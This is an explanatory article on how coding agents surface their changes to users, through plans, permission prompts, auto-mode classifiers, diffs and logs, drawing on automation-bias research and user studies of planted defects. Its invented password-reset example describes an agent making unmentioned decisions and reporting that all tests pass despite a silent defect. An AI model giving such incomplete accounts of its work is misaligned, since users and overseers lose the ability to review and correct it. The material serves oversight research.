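# How coding agents keep users informed of the changes they make, and whether users check them

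## What a coding agent changes and what its user sees

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges a programming task done. Well-known examples in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. The user describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent spends minutes or hours changing the program. It usually makes several decisions that the user never mentioned. How much the user learns about these changes and decisions depends on what the product displays and what the user reads.

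With older AI tools, programmers had less to find out about changes to their code, because they accepted or made each change themselves. Code completion proposes the next words or lines at the cursor, and the programmer accepts or ignores each proposal. A chatbot answers questions and writes code, which the programmer copies into the program and runs. An agent edits the program and runs the code itself. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a system that calls tools to search files, modify code or run commands, and then acts on the results. In the paper's example, a developer pastes a bug report into Cursor. The agent searches the code, describes the fault, attempts a fix and, after a further prompt, writes and runs a test. The developer then reads through the changes, notices a function call that the agent has wrongly altered, rejects that change and goes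 on to the five others. Cursor also has a setting that works like a chatbot. On its help page *Agent mode*, the company recommends "Ask" for answers without changes and "Agent" for most tasks.

### A password reset, from request to finished change

The following example is invented. The owner of a small online shop types a request to a coding agent: add a password reset feature.

The agent searches the project and finds the login module, the part of the program that checks passwords. It writes a page where customers can ask for a reset, and code that emails them a link. The link has to expire, but the request didn't include an expiry time, so the agent sets it to 24 hours. To send the email, it adds a software library, a package of code that other people wrote and maintain. It also edits the login module so that logging in and resetting a password share one routine. Then it runs the project's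 tests, which are small programs that check whether the code produces the expected results. One test fails, so the agent corrects its mistake. The tests then pass, and the agent reports that password reset works.

The agent also set the link to last 24 hours, added a library and changed the login module, none of which the owner had asked for or expected. All three changes may be sensible. The 24-hour lifetime gives slow customers time to use the link, but anyone who gets into a customer's mailbox the next morning could use it too. The library will need security updates for as long as the shop uses it, and a mistake in the login module could lock out customers who never asked for a reset.

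### Lines, decisions, actions and evidence

The owner may need to know four things about this work, and knowing one of them does not supply the others.

The plainest is which lines changed. A computer can work that out by comparing the old files with the new ones.

The agent also makes implicit decisions. These are choices about how the program behaves or is built that the request left open, and that the agent makes without telling the user. The 24 hours is an implicit decision, and so is the use of this library instead of another or none. The changed lines contain the lifetime, but only as a number among perhaps several hundred lines, and nothing marks it as a choice the owner might have a view on. In Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift*, a designer of developer tools recounts asking an AI assistant for a simple lint rule, an automatic check for suspect code. The assistant built an elaborate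 filter around the rule, and the filter silently discarded some of the findings. The designer found out only by noticing an unfamiliar constant as code scrolled past. One person's recollection can't show how common such cases are, but it shows that users can miss a decision even when the code containing it is on their screen.

The owner may also want to know what the agent read, downloaded, ran and tried without success while it worked. Some actions don't change the program. If the agent sent a trial email to a real customer, comparing files would not show it.

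The last item is the evidence that the result works, and passing tests provide it only for the behavior they exercise. Suppose the reset link still works after the customer has used it once, but no test tries a link twice. The agent could truthfully report that all tests pass even though the feature is unsafe. This would be a silent defect, an error in the agent's code that the available tests do not reveal.

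### The channels

The user gets some of this information through check-ins, which are any points where the agent stops to ask or tell the user something. The rest is in displays and records that the user can choose whether to read.

When a coding agent makes a plan, it describes the changes it intends to make and asks the user to approve them before it edits anything. In Claude Code, the user switches to plan mode, and the agent then reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes the plan. According to Anthropic, the user can edit the plan's text, send it back or approve it, and when approving it can choose to review each later edit or let the agent proceed. Changing course takes little work at this stage because no code has been written yet. A plan for the password reset would probably name the library and the login module, which are large enough to plan around. It might well omit the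 link lifetime, since the agent may not make that choice until it writes the line that sets it.

With a permission prompt, the agent stops just before a single action, such as running a command, and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. Products differ in what triggers a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but it asks before using the network. The shop owner would therefore see a prompt before Codex downloaded the library.

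When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced "auto mode" in March, Claude Code still asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command. In current versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code normally start in auto mode. Edits inside the project folder mostly go ahead without a prompt, and a second AI model, the classifier, reviews most other actions in the user's place. The classifier's default rules, as Anthropic lists them, permit the agent to install libraries declared in the project's manifest, which is the project's list of the libraries it needs. The agent can edit the manifest, so on a plain reading of those rules it could install the new library without the owner seeing a prompt. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, which removes the most natural occasion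 to ask how long a link should last.

The classifier blocks many dangerous actions, such as deleting a test that guards login security. It also treats a limit the user states in conversation as a reason to block, so an owner who had said "install nothing new" would have some protection. But a 24-hour lifetime is neither dangerous nor forbidden, so the classifier has no such reason to block it.

Other companies offer similar substitutes as options. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a reviewer agent answers Codex's requests to cross the project boundary but doesn't review routine work inside it. In Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, a classifier can allow an action, try a different approach or refer it to the user. Wang and colleagues argued in April 2026, based on their survey, that no deployed system trusts a model alone to judge whether an action is safe. That claim is now hard to defend for Claude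 Code's default sessions, although users can still add rules that force an approval prompt.

While the agent works, a live activity feed lists its actions in order, early enough for the user to interrupt. Developers have been shortening this feed. At the start of 2026, Claude Code replaced the names of the files the agent was reading with a count, such as "Read 4 files". Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, explained that users do not want to "drown in a sea of log output". Agents that once ran unattended for less than 30 seconds now ran for hours or days, and the feed had grown longer. Several users replied that they used the file names to catch an agent heading the wrong way. One, a chief technology officer, wanted to see only what the agent read in the first three seconds, before turning to another task. The team then added a setting that brings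 the names back. Anthropic has also switched off summaries of the model's reasoning by default in interactive sessions. GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026) describes a log that similarly collapses the work of subagents, helpers to which the main agent hands part of a task, until the user expands it.

A diff shows the lines added to and removed from a program between two versions. It is available as soon as the agent has edited something, and it shows line changes more exactly than any other channel, but it doesn't give the reasons for them. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, VS Code's list of pending edits leaves out changes that the agent made through terminal commands or scripts, so it could miss an install command's changes to the manifest. Codex's diff can include changes the agent didn't make. According to OpenAI's *Review*, it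 covers every uncommitted change in the project, including the user's own, unless the user narrows it to the agent's last turn. In VS Code, the edits are already on disk while they await review, and pressing "Keep" only clears the marking, so a user who never opens the diff has in effect accepted the edits.

When the agent finishes, it writes a summary. This is the natural place for a sentence such as "links expire after 24 hours", which any shop owner could understand without reading code. But the agent will leave out any choice it didn't recognize as one. Google has tried to give users more evidence by having Antigravity produce task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, under the slogan "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* describes a plan and task list before coding, diffs during it, and a walkthrough afterwards that explains the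 work and verifies the results. A recording of a customer resetting a password would be good evidence that the link works once, but it would not reveal the defect that lets the same link work twice.

A pull request is a proposed set of code changes with a written description, submitted for review before it is merged. It shows the diff and the summary to colleagues as well as the person who gave the task. With cloud agents, it can appear long before the work is done. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* describes a first commit (a saved set of changes) that may be empty, followed by others as the agent works. At the end, a reviewer sees the net result but not the commands or most of the failed attempts.

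For those, the user can consult the trajectory, the full record of what an agent read, ran, tried and wrote during a task. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes the company's version, a session log that contains the model's reasoning and its use of tools. The user can read the log while the agent works and send a correction, which the agent takes up after its current step. Since March 2026, every commit by the agent has carried a permanent link to the log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). A reader who wondered why the agent chose 24 hours could follow the link from the commit and look for the reason. But the reader would already have to be questioning the choice, and the log may not contain the reason.

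Finally, a checkpoint is a saved state of the files to which the user can return. Claude Code makes one before each request from the user. A checkpoint tells the user almost nothing about what changed, but it makes an unexpected change easier to reverse once the user has found it some other way. Anthropic cautions that rewinding does not undo file changes made by shell commands, or most edits by subagents. The owner could get the old login module back and still have the library installed. Microsoft gives a similar warning about network requests and deployments in VS Code.

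For the password reset, the channels would expose the three surprises roughly like this:

| Channel | 24-hour links | New library | Edited login module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Only if the agent foresaw the choice | Probably | Probably |
| Permission prompt | Only where the user approves each edit | Yes in Codex by default; perhaps not in Claude Code's auto mode | Only where the user approves each edit or has marked the file as sensitive |
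| Live activity feed | Unlikely | As a passing install command | As a file name, if the feed shows names |
| Diff | As one number among many lines | As a line in the manifest, if the diff covers it | Yes, line by line |
| Written summary | If the agent mentions it | If the agent mentions it | If the agent mentions it |
| Pull request | As in the diff and summary | As in the diff and summary | As in the diff and summary |
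| Trajectory | In the record of the edit, perhaps with a reason | Yes, with the command | Yes, with the steps before it |
| Checkpoint with undo | Can reverse it | May leave it in place | Can reverse it |

The link lifetime is the hardest to notice. A user can recognise the library and the login module by name in a list, but will see that the lifetime was a decision only by reading the right line and realising that it could have been different.

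### Attention and control

The owner of a program risks losing agency, meaning the ability to know which choices the agent is making about the program and to make or reverse them. Owners have little agency if they can undo changes but don't know about them, or if they get a full log but have no time to read it.

Over-reliance means accepting an agent's work when checking it would have shown it to be wrong or unwanted. If the owner merges the password reset without reading it, that is over-reliance if they would have objected to the 24 hours. Otherwise it is a reasonable way to save time, but the owner cannot tell which it was without checking. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or the absence of output, instead of checking for oneself. An owner shows this bias when they see no prompt and conclude that nothing important happened.

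Showing users everything would not solve this. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent can increase the mental load on developers, who have to understand both its reasoning and its changes to the code. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request to refactor the authentication module, which means reorganising the login code without changing what it does. When Claude Code asked about each action, that one request could trigger dozens of permission prompts. The likely result is approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention to permission prompts as their number grows.

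So each choice the agent reports takes some of the user's attention, and each one it omits is left to the agent. Even the small password reset involves many more choices than the three surprises, such as how long a new password must be, whether the site should reveal that an address has no account, and whether a reset should log the customer out on other devices. Answering every such question would take the owner longer than writing the request did, but if the agent never asks, it makes all these choices itself. In current products, the agent and the company that set its defaults mostly decide which few questions reach the owner.

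## Why people stop checking reliable automation and when an interruption is worth it

An owner who has merged ten good changes from a coding agent has less reason to read the eleventh. Chemical plant operators and pilots of automated aircraft faced a similar situation long before coding agents existed, and most of the theory about checking automated work comes from studies of them.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

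In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how a plant's designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the remaining tasks, mainly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. She argued that people are bad at watching for faults, and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

Bainbridge wrote, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect unlikely faults. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators don't monitor equipment closely after it has worked acceptably for a long time. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but this didn't guarantee attention, because people can write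 down numbers without noticing what they are. The owner of the online shop can likewise press "approve" without noticing what the change is.

Taking over from automation is hard because the operator needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A user who gets a question from a coding agent after an hour of other work has had no such preparation. People also gradually forget knowledge they don't use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have. A programmer who wrote the login module by hand may recognise a bad edit to it at a glance, but may be slower to do so after a year of delegating.

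Bainbridge also thought designers were asking operators to do the impossible. They install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check that its decisions are good. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If people must check each decision, Bainbridge wrote, the computer has to use methods they can follow and work at a pace they can keep up with, even when this is less efficient.

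Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault can hide it until it is out of control. Coding agents can also hide errors by repairing their work until the tests pass. This removes the errors users would have seen most easily and leaves any defects the tests miss.

Bainbridge's argument is based on other people's experiments and on industrial experience, and not all of it applies to programming. The half-hour limit concerns continuous watching, so it applies better to a live activity feed than to a diff, which the user can read at any time. Looking for something that is hardly ever there is difficult in both.

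### Too much reliance and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both. In a case of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

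Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. If a coding agent improves but its warning system stays the same, a larger share of the warnings are false, so each one is less worth reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 1,000 changes and 20 are bad. A warning system that flags 90% of the bad changes and 10% of the good ones gives 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so about one warning in six is right. If the agent improves and only 5 changes are bad, the same system gives 4 or 5 correct warnings and about 100 false ones, so roughly one in 23 is right.

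People start to ignore warnings when too many are false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls this the cry-wolf effect, and cites earlier research in which a person with an alarm did better than the person alone only if the false alarm rate was fairly low. A user can trust a coding agent's edits too much (misuse) while also paying too little attention to its prompts (disuse).

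### Attention, omission and commission

Researchers used to study complacency (poor monitoring of automation) separately from automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with monitoring. Both novices and experts show it, and simple practice does not cure it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either. On this account, a developer who writes one feature while an agent builds another is working under conditions in which monitoring suffers.

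Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as the shop owner would by approving the new library because the agent had wrongly said the project could not send email without it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not point it out, as the owner would by merging the 24-hour links because no prompt had mentioned them. Implicit decisions mostly lead to errors of omission.

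Attention may also explain why people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Each check that finds nothing gives the user a reason to spend the next few minutes on something else. Expectation probably contributes too, because a user who has seen fifty sound changes will tend to assume the agent had a reason for an odd line in the next one. So halving an agent's error rate may reduce the number of errors that reach the finished program by less than half.

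A second AI model can check the work to spare the user's attention, but models can also defer too much to what they are told. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in pairs of C or C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. The models also received notes from a code analysis program, some of them fabricated. When a false note indicated that a missing safety check was present, the models detected up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than they did with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In tests on seven more models, false assurances again swayed verdicts more than false alarms did. Each model judged single functions in isolation, which is a narrower job than reviewing an agent's whole session,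 but an agent's closing report that all is well is the kind of assurance these models tended to accept.

### Horvitz on when software should interrupt

If people can't watch everything, the software has to choose when to ask for their attention. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats this as a problem in decision theory. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to see a calendar or schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

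Leave asking aside for a moment. Either the user wants the service or not, and the software either acts or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Let g be the probability that the user wants the service, a the utility lost by acting when the user doesn't want it, and b the utility lost by failing to act when the user does. Acting has the higher expected utility when g × b is greater than (1 − g) × a, which means when

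g > a / (a + b).

If needless action does 1 unit of harm and a missed opportunity does 3, the software should act once g passes 0.25. Horvitz noted that unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises a and therefore the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, which raises b and lowers the threshold.

Asking the user is less harmful than taking an unwanted action but less useful than taking a wanted one, so it tends to be best when g, the probability that the user wants the action, is neither high nor low. Suppose the right outcome is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a question 0.8 whatever the answer. The software should then do nothing when g is below 0.2, act when g is above 0.8, and ask in between. If the user is so absorbed that a question is worth only 0.6, the software should ask only when g is between 0.4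 and 0.6.

LookOut let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz also recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, so he had LookOut wait longer before making an offer on those. Designers of coding tools have since tested when an agent should intervene in an editor.

A coding agent's user, unlike LookOut's, may not know the answer to the question they are asked, and the equations do not cover this difference. A person who has just read an email knows whether they want to schedule a meeting, so they can answer LookOut's question immediately and correctly. But the shop owner may not know whether an edit to the login module is safe. If they wrongly answer "yes", the question has taken up their time without preventing the unsafe edit.

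### A rule for coding agents

A simple rule can take this into account. Let p be the chance that the user would not want a given change. Let q be the chance that the user notices an unwanted change if the agent asks, and L the loss the user avoids by noticing. Let c be the loss the interruption causes.

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user still misses the problem with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is p × (1 − q) × L, plus c. Asking is better when

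p × q × L > c.

The numbers from here to the end of the worked example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the shop owner would object to links that last 24 hours. Fixing this after release would take an hour, and a question takes two minutes. If the agent asks in plain words how long a link should last, the owner might see the problem half the time. The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes, so the question is worth asking. Now suppose the agent instead requests approval for a 300-line edit, one line of which contains the number 24. The decision is the same, but the owner's chance of noticing the problem might be only 2%. The expected saving is then about 15 seconds, which is less than the two minutes the request takes.

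L depends on how easily the user can reverse the change. A checkpoint lowers L for an edit to a file, but not for an email already sent to a customer. The rule also omits the harm done when users refuse good changes, which must be added to c. Some users would have found the problem by reading the diff unprompted, so strictly q should count only how much the question raises the chance of noticing it.

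### What an interruption costs

Research on office work suggests that measuring only speed and quality can miss the harm interruptions do. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports an experiment in which people finished interrupted tasks in less time than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They seemed to make up for the interruptions by working faster, and they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

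A coding agent's prompts also interrupt people whose work is already fragmented. In *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) observed 24 information workers and found that fragmented work was common. The study predates coding agents, so it could not measure the delay that supervising one adds. An agent that stops for approval does nothing until the user answers, so a two-minute question can delay the work by an hour if the user has gone to lunch. If the choice is easy to reverse, the agent could avoid this delay by making it provisionally, carrying on, and listing it for later review.

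### What happens when prompts multiply

So far we have treated q as fixed for each question. The cry-wolf effect and research on complacency both suggest that q falls as prompts become more frequent, and company approval records give some evidence of how much.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes and 2 are bad. If it asks about all of them, the user skims and notices a bad one only 15% of the time, catching 0.3 bad changes on average. If it asks about only the 10 changes it considers riskiest, the user reads more carefully and notices a bad one 60% of the time. When those 10 include 1.6 of the 2 bad changes on average, the user catches 0.96, more than three times as many with a tenth of the prompts. But if the agent is poor at judging risk and the 10 include only 0.4 bad changes on average, the user catches 0.24, fewer than when the agent asked about everything.

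The table adds a value for time, with each bad change that the user catches saving 60 minutes and each prompt costing one.

| Policy | Bad changes among those asked about | q | Caught on average | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 100 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −82 |
| Ask about 10, good judgement of risk | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.96 | +48 |
| Ask about 10, poor judgement of risk | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 | +4 |

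Selective asking catches more bad changes than asking about everything only if the 10 changes it asks about include, on average, at least a quarter of the 2 bad ones. Ten changes picked at random would include a tenth. Even with poor judgement, selective asking saves more time because it uses so few prompts. Asking about everything is better only when a bad change wastes more than 1,500 times as much time as a prompt, or 25 hours if a prompt takes one minute. A mistake that locks every customer out of the shop might well waste that much. Even with good judgement, selective asking misses about half of the bad changes.

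If q falls with each added prompt, the simple rule allows too many prompts. Each extra prompt takes the user's time and also makes them slightly less likely to notice problems in all the others. Suppose q falls steadily from 0.6 at 10 prompts to 0.15 at 100, or 0.005 per prompt. In the case with good judgement, the other 90 changes include an expected 0.4 bad ones, so an eleventh prompt has about a 0.0044 chance of concerning a bad change. That prompt adds roughly 0.0026 to the expected number of bad changes caught, but the lower q on the first ten prompts, which cover 1.6 bad changes, subtracts 0.005 × 1.6 = 0.008. The eleventh prompt would therefore do harm even if answering it took no time.

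This depends on how well the agent can tell which of its changes are risky. It may not do this well, because the model that estimates the risk is often the one that made the change. If the agent overlooked that a password reset link should work only once, it is unlikely to rank that code among its riskiest changes. It can more easily flag recognisable types of change, such as new libraries or edits to login code, but flagging by type will miss bad decisions in ordinary-looking files.

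### Making checks cheaper, or requiring them

An agent can also raise q by changing what the user sees with each question, most obviously by adding an explanation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, according to Liu and Gao's summary of the research on people.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and skip the check when it isn't worth it. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the payment for a right answer all affected how much participants over-relied on the AI. An explanation that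 is as hard to follow as the maze saves no effort, which may be why many earlier studies found that explanations made no difference.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This fits the view that people choose to over-rely on automation to save effort, because telling them to be careful doesn't make checking any easier. It also fits the view that over-reliance is not a choice, because people continue even when told not to. A better test would be to make checking nearly effortless and see whether people still miss errors. If they do, effort cannot be the whole explanation.

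Mazes are also a favourable case because anyone can trace a marked path and see whether it hits a wall. A coding agent's explanation that "24 hours is a common lifetime for reset links" takes seconds to read but gives the owner no way to check whether 24 hours suits the shop, so it may only reassure them. On the cost-benefit account, the owner would gain more from a short recording of someone trying to use the same link twice, because they could see the result without knowing the code.

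Cognitive forcing takes the opposite approach and makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants who made decisions about nutrition with an AI's help. Depending on the design, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

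An agent could apply the first design by asking the shop owner how long a link should last before revealing that it had chosen 24 hours. The owner would then have to think about the choice instead of just approving it. But people delegate work largely so that they don't have to answer every question themselves, and giving an answer takes longer than clicking to approve. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid designs that users dislike. Cognitive forcing therefore looks better suited to a few high-stakes decisions than to every edit.

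Liu and Gao tried similar remedies on AI reviewers, including having the model commit to a verdict first. Instructions did not reliably help. The most promising instruction presented the assurances as claims to verify. It raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain did not replicate on new code. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate call and then show it which notes had failed. This recovered 12 points of accuracy under false assurances for one model, while a second model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant. In a small preliminary study, a checklist lowered accuracy. A model judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly without help, but only 5 or 6 when it had to work through a list of safety obligations, because it declared more functions safe after finishing the list. Bainbridge's operators had a similar problem when they filled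 in their logs without noticing the numbers. The results from AI reviewers can only suggest what might work for people.

### Predictions for coding agents

If this account of attention is right, users who receive many prompts should notice a smaller share of the bad changes than users who receive few. An experiment could plant the same bad change in sessions with 10 and with 100 prompts. If users caught it equally often in both, the only drawback of frequent prompts would be the time they take.

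Asking users only about risky changes should catch more bad changes than asking about every change, but only if the agent judges risk well. Researchers can measure how well it does this by having people review every change in a sample of sessions and counting how many of the unwanted changes the agent had flagged. If the flagged changes were no worse than a random selection, saving time would be the only reason to ask selectively.

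On the cost-benefit account, explanations should help when they make a change quicker to check, for example by demonstrating it or pointing to the one line that matters. Explanations that merely sound plausible should do little, or should lead users to accept more bad changes along with good ones. If users caught just as many errors after reading a fluent justification as after seeing a quick demonstration, that would be evidence against the account.

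Selective prompts may also increase errors of omission, where users miss problems that the agent didn't flag, because users could take the absence of a prompt as a sign that a change is safe. If so, people whose agent flags some changes would find fewer problems in the unflagged ones than people whose agent flags nothing. If both groups checked the unflagged changes equally well, an agent could prompt selectively without making its users less careful about the rest.

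## Experiments on whether users catch an agent's mistakes

Researchers usually plant the mistakes in these experiments, because they need to know where the mistakes are to count how many users catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) came closest to everyday work with a coding agent. In this laboratory study, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes wrong.

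Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they barely looked at an agent's work unless it had stopped working. Another had started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. So the researchers designed the experiment to compare obvious mistakes with ones that users would notice only if they checked.

### Six tasks with an unreliable agent

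The tasks resembled routine programming for a gym, such as merging overlapping class times or building a waiting list. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. They had to pass a set of hidden tests before handing in a task, and the instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

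Participants completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, one task came with correct code, one with a silent defect and one with a blatant defect. The blatant defect made the tests fail and was pointed out in a comment, while code with the silent defect passed the tests. The order varied between participants, and everyone saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second round.

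In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The planted code treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it, so a member who paid $50 and got it all back still had a total of $50. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

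Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 fixed an error that merged two classes when one began at the moment the other ended. Because the 39% is an average over six defects, a different six could give a very different figure.

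Participants probably did better in the second round partly because they saw their results between rounds. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap". Users of a real agent rarely see graded results after three tasks, so the first-round rate of 28% is probably closer to what an unsuspecting user would achieve. But people may check more at work than in a laboratory. Another participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have put more effort into a serious one.

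### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages to the agent and the code they ran to trace how far each person got on each silent-defect task. Nearly all the participants checked something.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
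| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes one defect in each round that a participant fixed without a targeted test.

Most of the losses came between the first two rows. Many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. One mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases. By contrast, a participant who was merging duplicate tags noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, although the code was required to ignore case. The code failed when they tested it with mixed case.

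In five tasks, participants ran tests that exposed the defect but did not realise what the output meant. In four more, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

A prompt reminding users to check the code would mostly affect the first row, which is already above 90%. A message such as "no test includes a refund" would affect the second, because it shows the user what to try. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools point out untested requirements, but they did not test such a tool. In the second round, participants were no more likely to check, but more of them recognised and fixed the defect. Their checks also seemed better targeted, though that improvement was not statistically significant.

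Another proposal is to give users less to read by having them review AI-written assertions instead of whole functions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can do this. They showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, ten functions, each with an assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written. The errors in the assertions were the models' own, so the researchers did not need to plant any.

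Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions, but they also accepted 51% of the wrong ones. One wrong assertion was for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The assertion fails on correct output whenever the first list contains a shared item twice, but only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error.

Most of the assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining them. Even accurate comments did not improve participants' judgement. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. This supports the earlier suspicion that an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. A user may see that a vague comment matches the function's description and never look at the condition that is wrong.

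Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more developers to think aloud. They often worked through an input that would break the assertion, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. Like the gym participants, they had little trouble running an example once they knew which one to run.

### When the failure is visible

Small bugs are much easier to deal with once a test has failed. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students described a program to an AI, which wrote the code. If the code passed the hidden tests, the system tried to swap it for a version with a small bug, such as a counter that goes up by two instead of one. The students saw that a test had failed, and they already knew that the AI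 was likely to make mistakes.

When the first code beginners received contained a planted bug and they chose to edit it, 92% got it working before sending another prompt. The gym study had different participants and tasks, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But beginners repaired nearly all the faults that a test exposed, while more experienced programmers missed most of the silent ones, which suggests that noticing a fault is harder than fixing it.

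Planted bugs may also be unusually easy to repair, because each is one small fault in a working program, while an agent that misunderstands a request may write code that is wrong throughout. When the AI's own code failed, often because the student's prompt had described the task wrongly, only 63% of students who first tried editing the code succeeded that way.

In the gym study, participants fixed silent defects more often right after a blatant one. They fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came on the next task, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as a sign that failure renews attention and that a single success can reduce it again. That fits the research on complacency, and one participant reported treating later code as suspicious after an obvious error.

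The evidence is thin, however. The 11 tasks came from only six participants. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the paper's counts differ slightly. It reports that participants fixed 40% of the silent defects that followed a blatant one in the same round, which is 14 of 35, but the separate counts of 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 add up to only 13 fixes. If the missing fix belongs with the 11 tasks, the comparison becomes 12 of 24 against 2 of 11. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, then gives a p-value of about 0.14 instead of the reported 0.023, so chance would be a reasonable explanation for the difference.

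Overall, users caught silent defects at about the same rate after a blatant one (40%) as before it (39%). This comparison is also flawed, because half of the tasks in the "before" group come from the second round, when everyone had already met a blatant defect in the first. A better experiment would vary the number of successful tasks after a failure, with many more people tested at each number.

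### Skill and time

Self-rated programming skill predicted success in the gym study. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The figures for beginners and advanced programmers are rough because there were only six and seven people in those groups. People who often delegated work to agents were not detectably more thorough or more successful.

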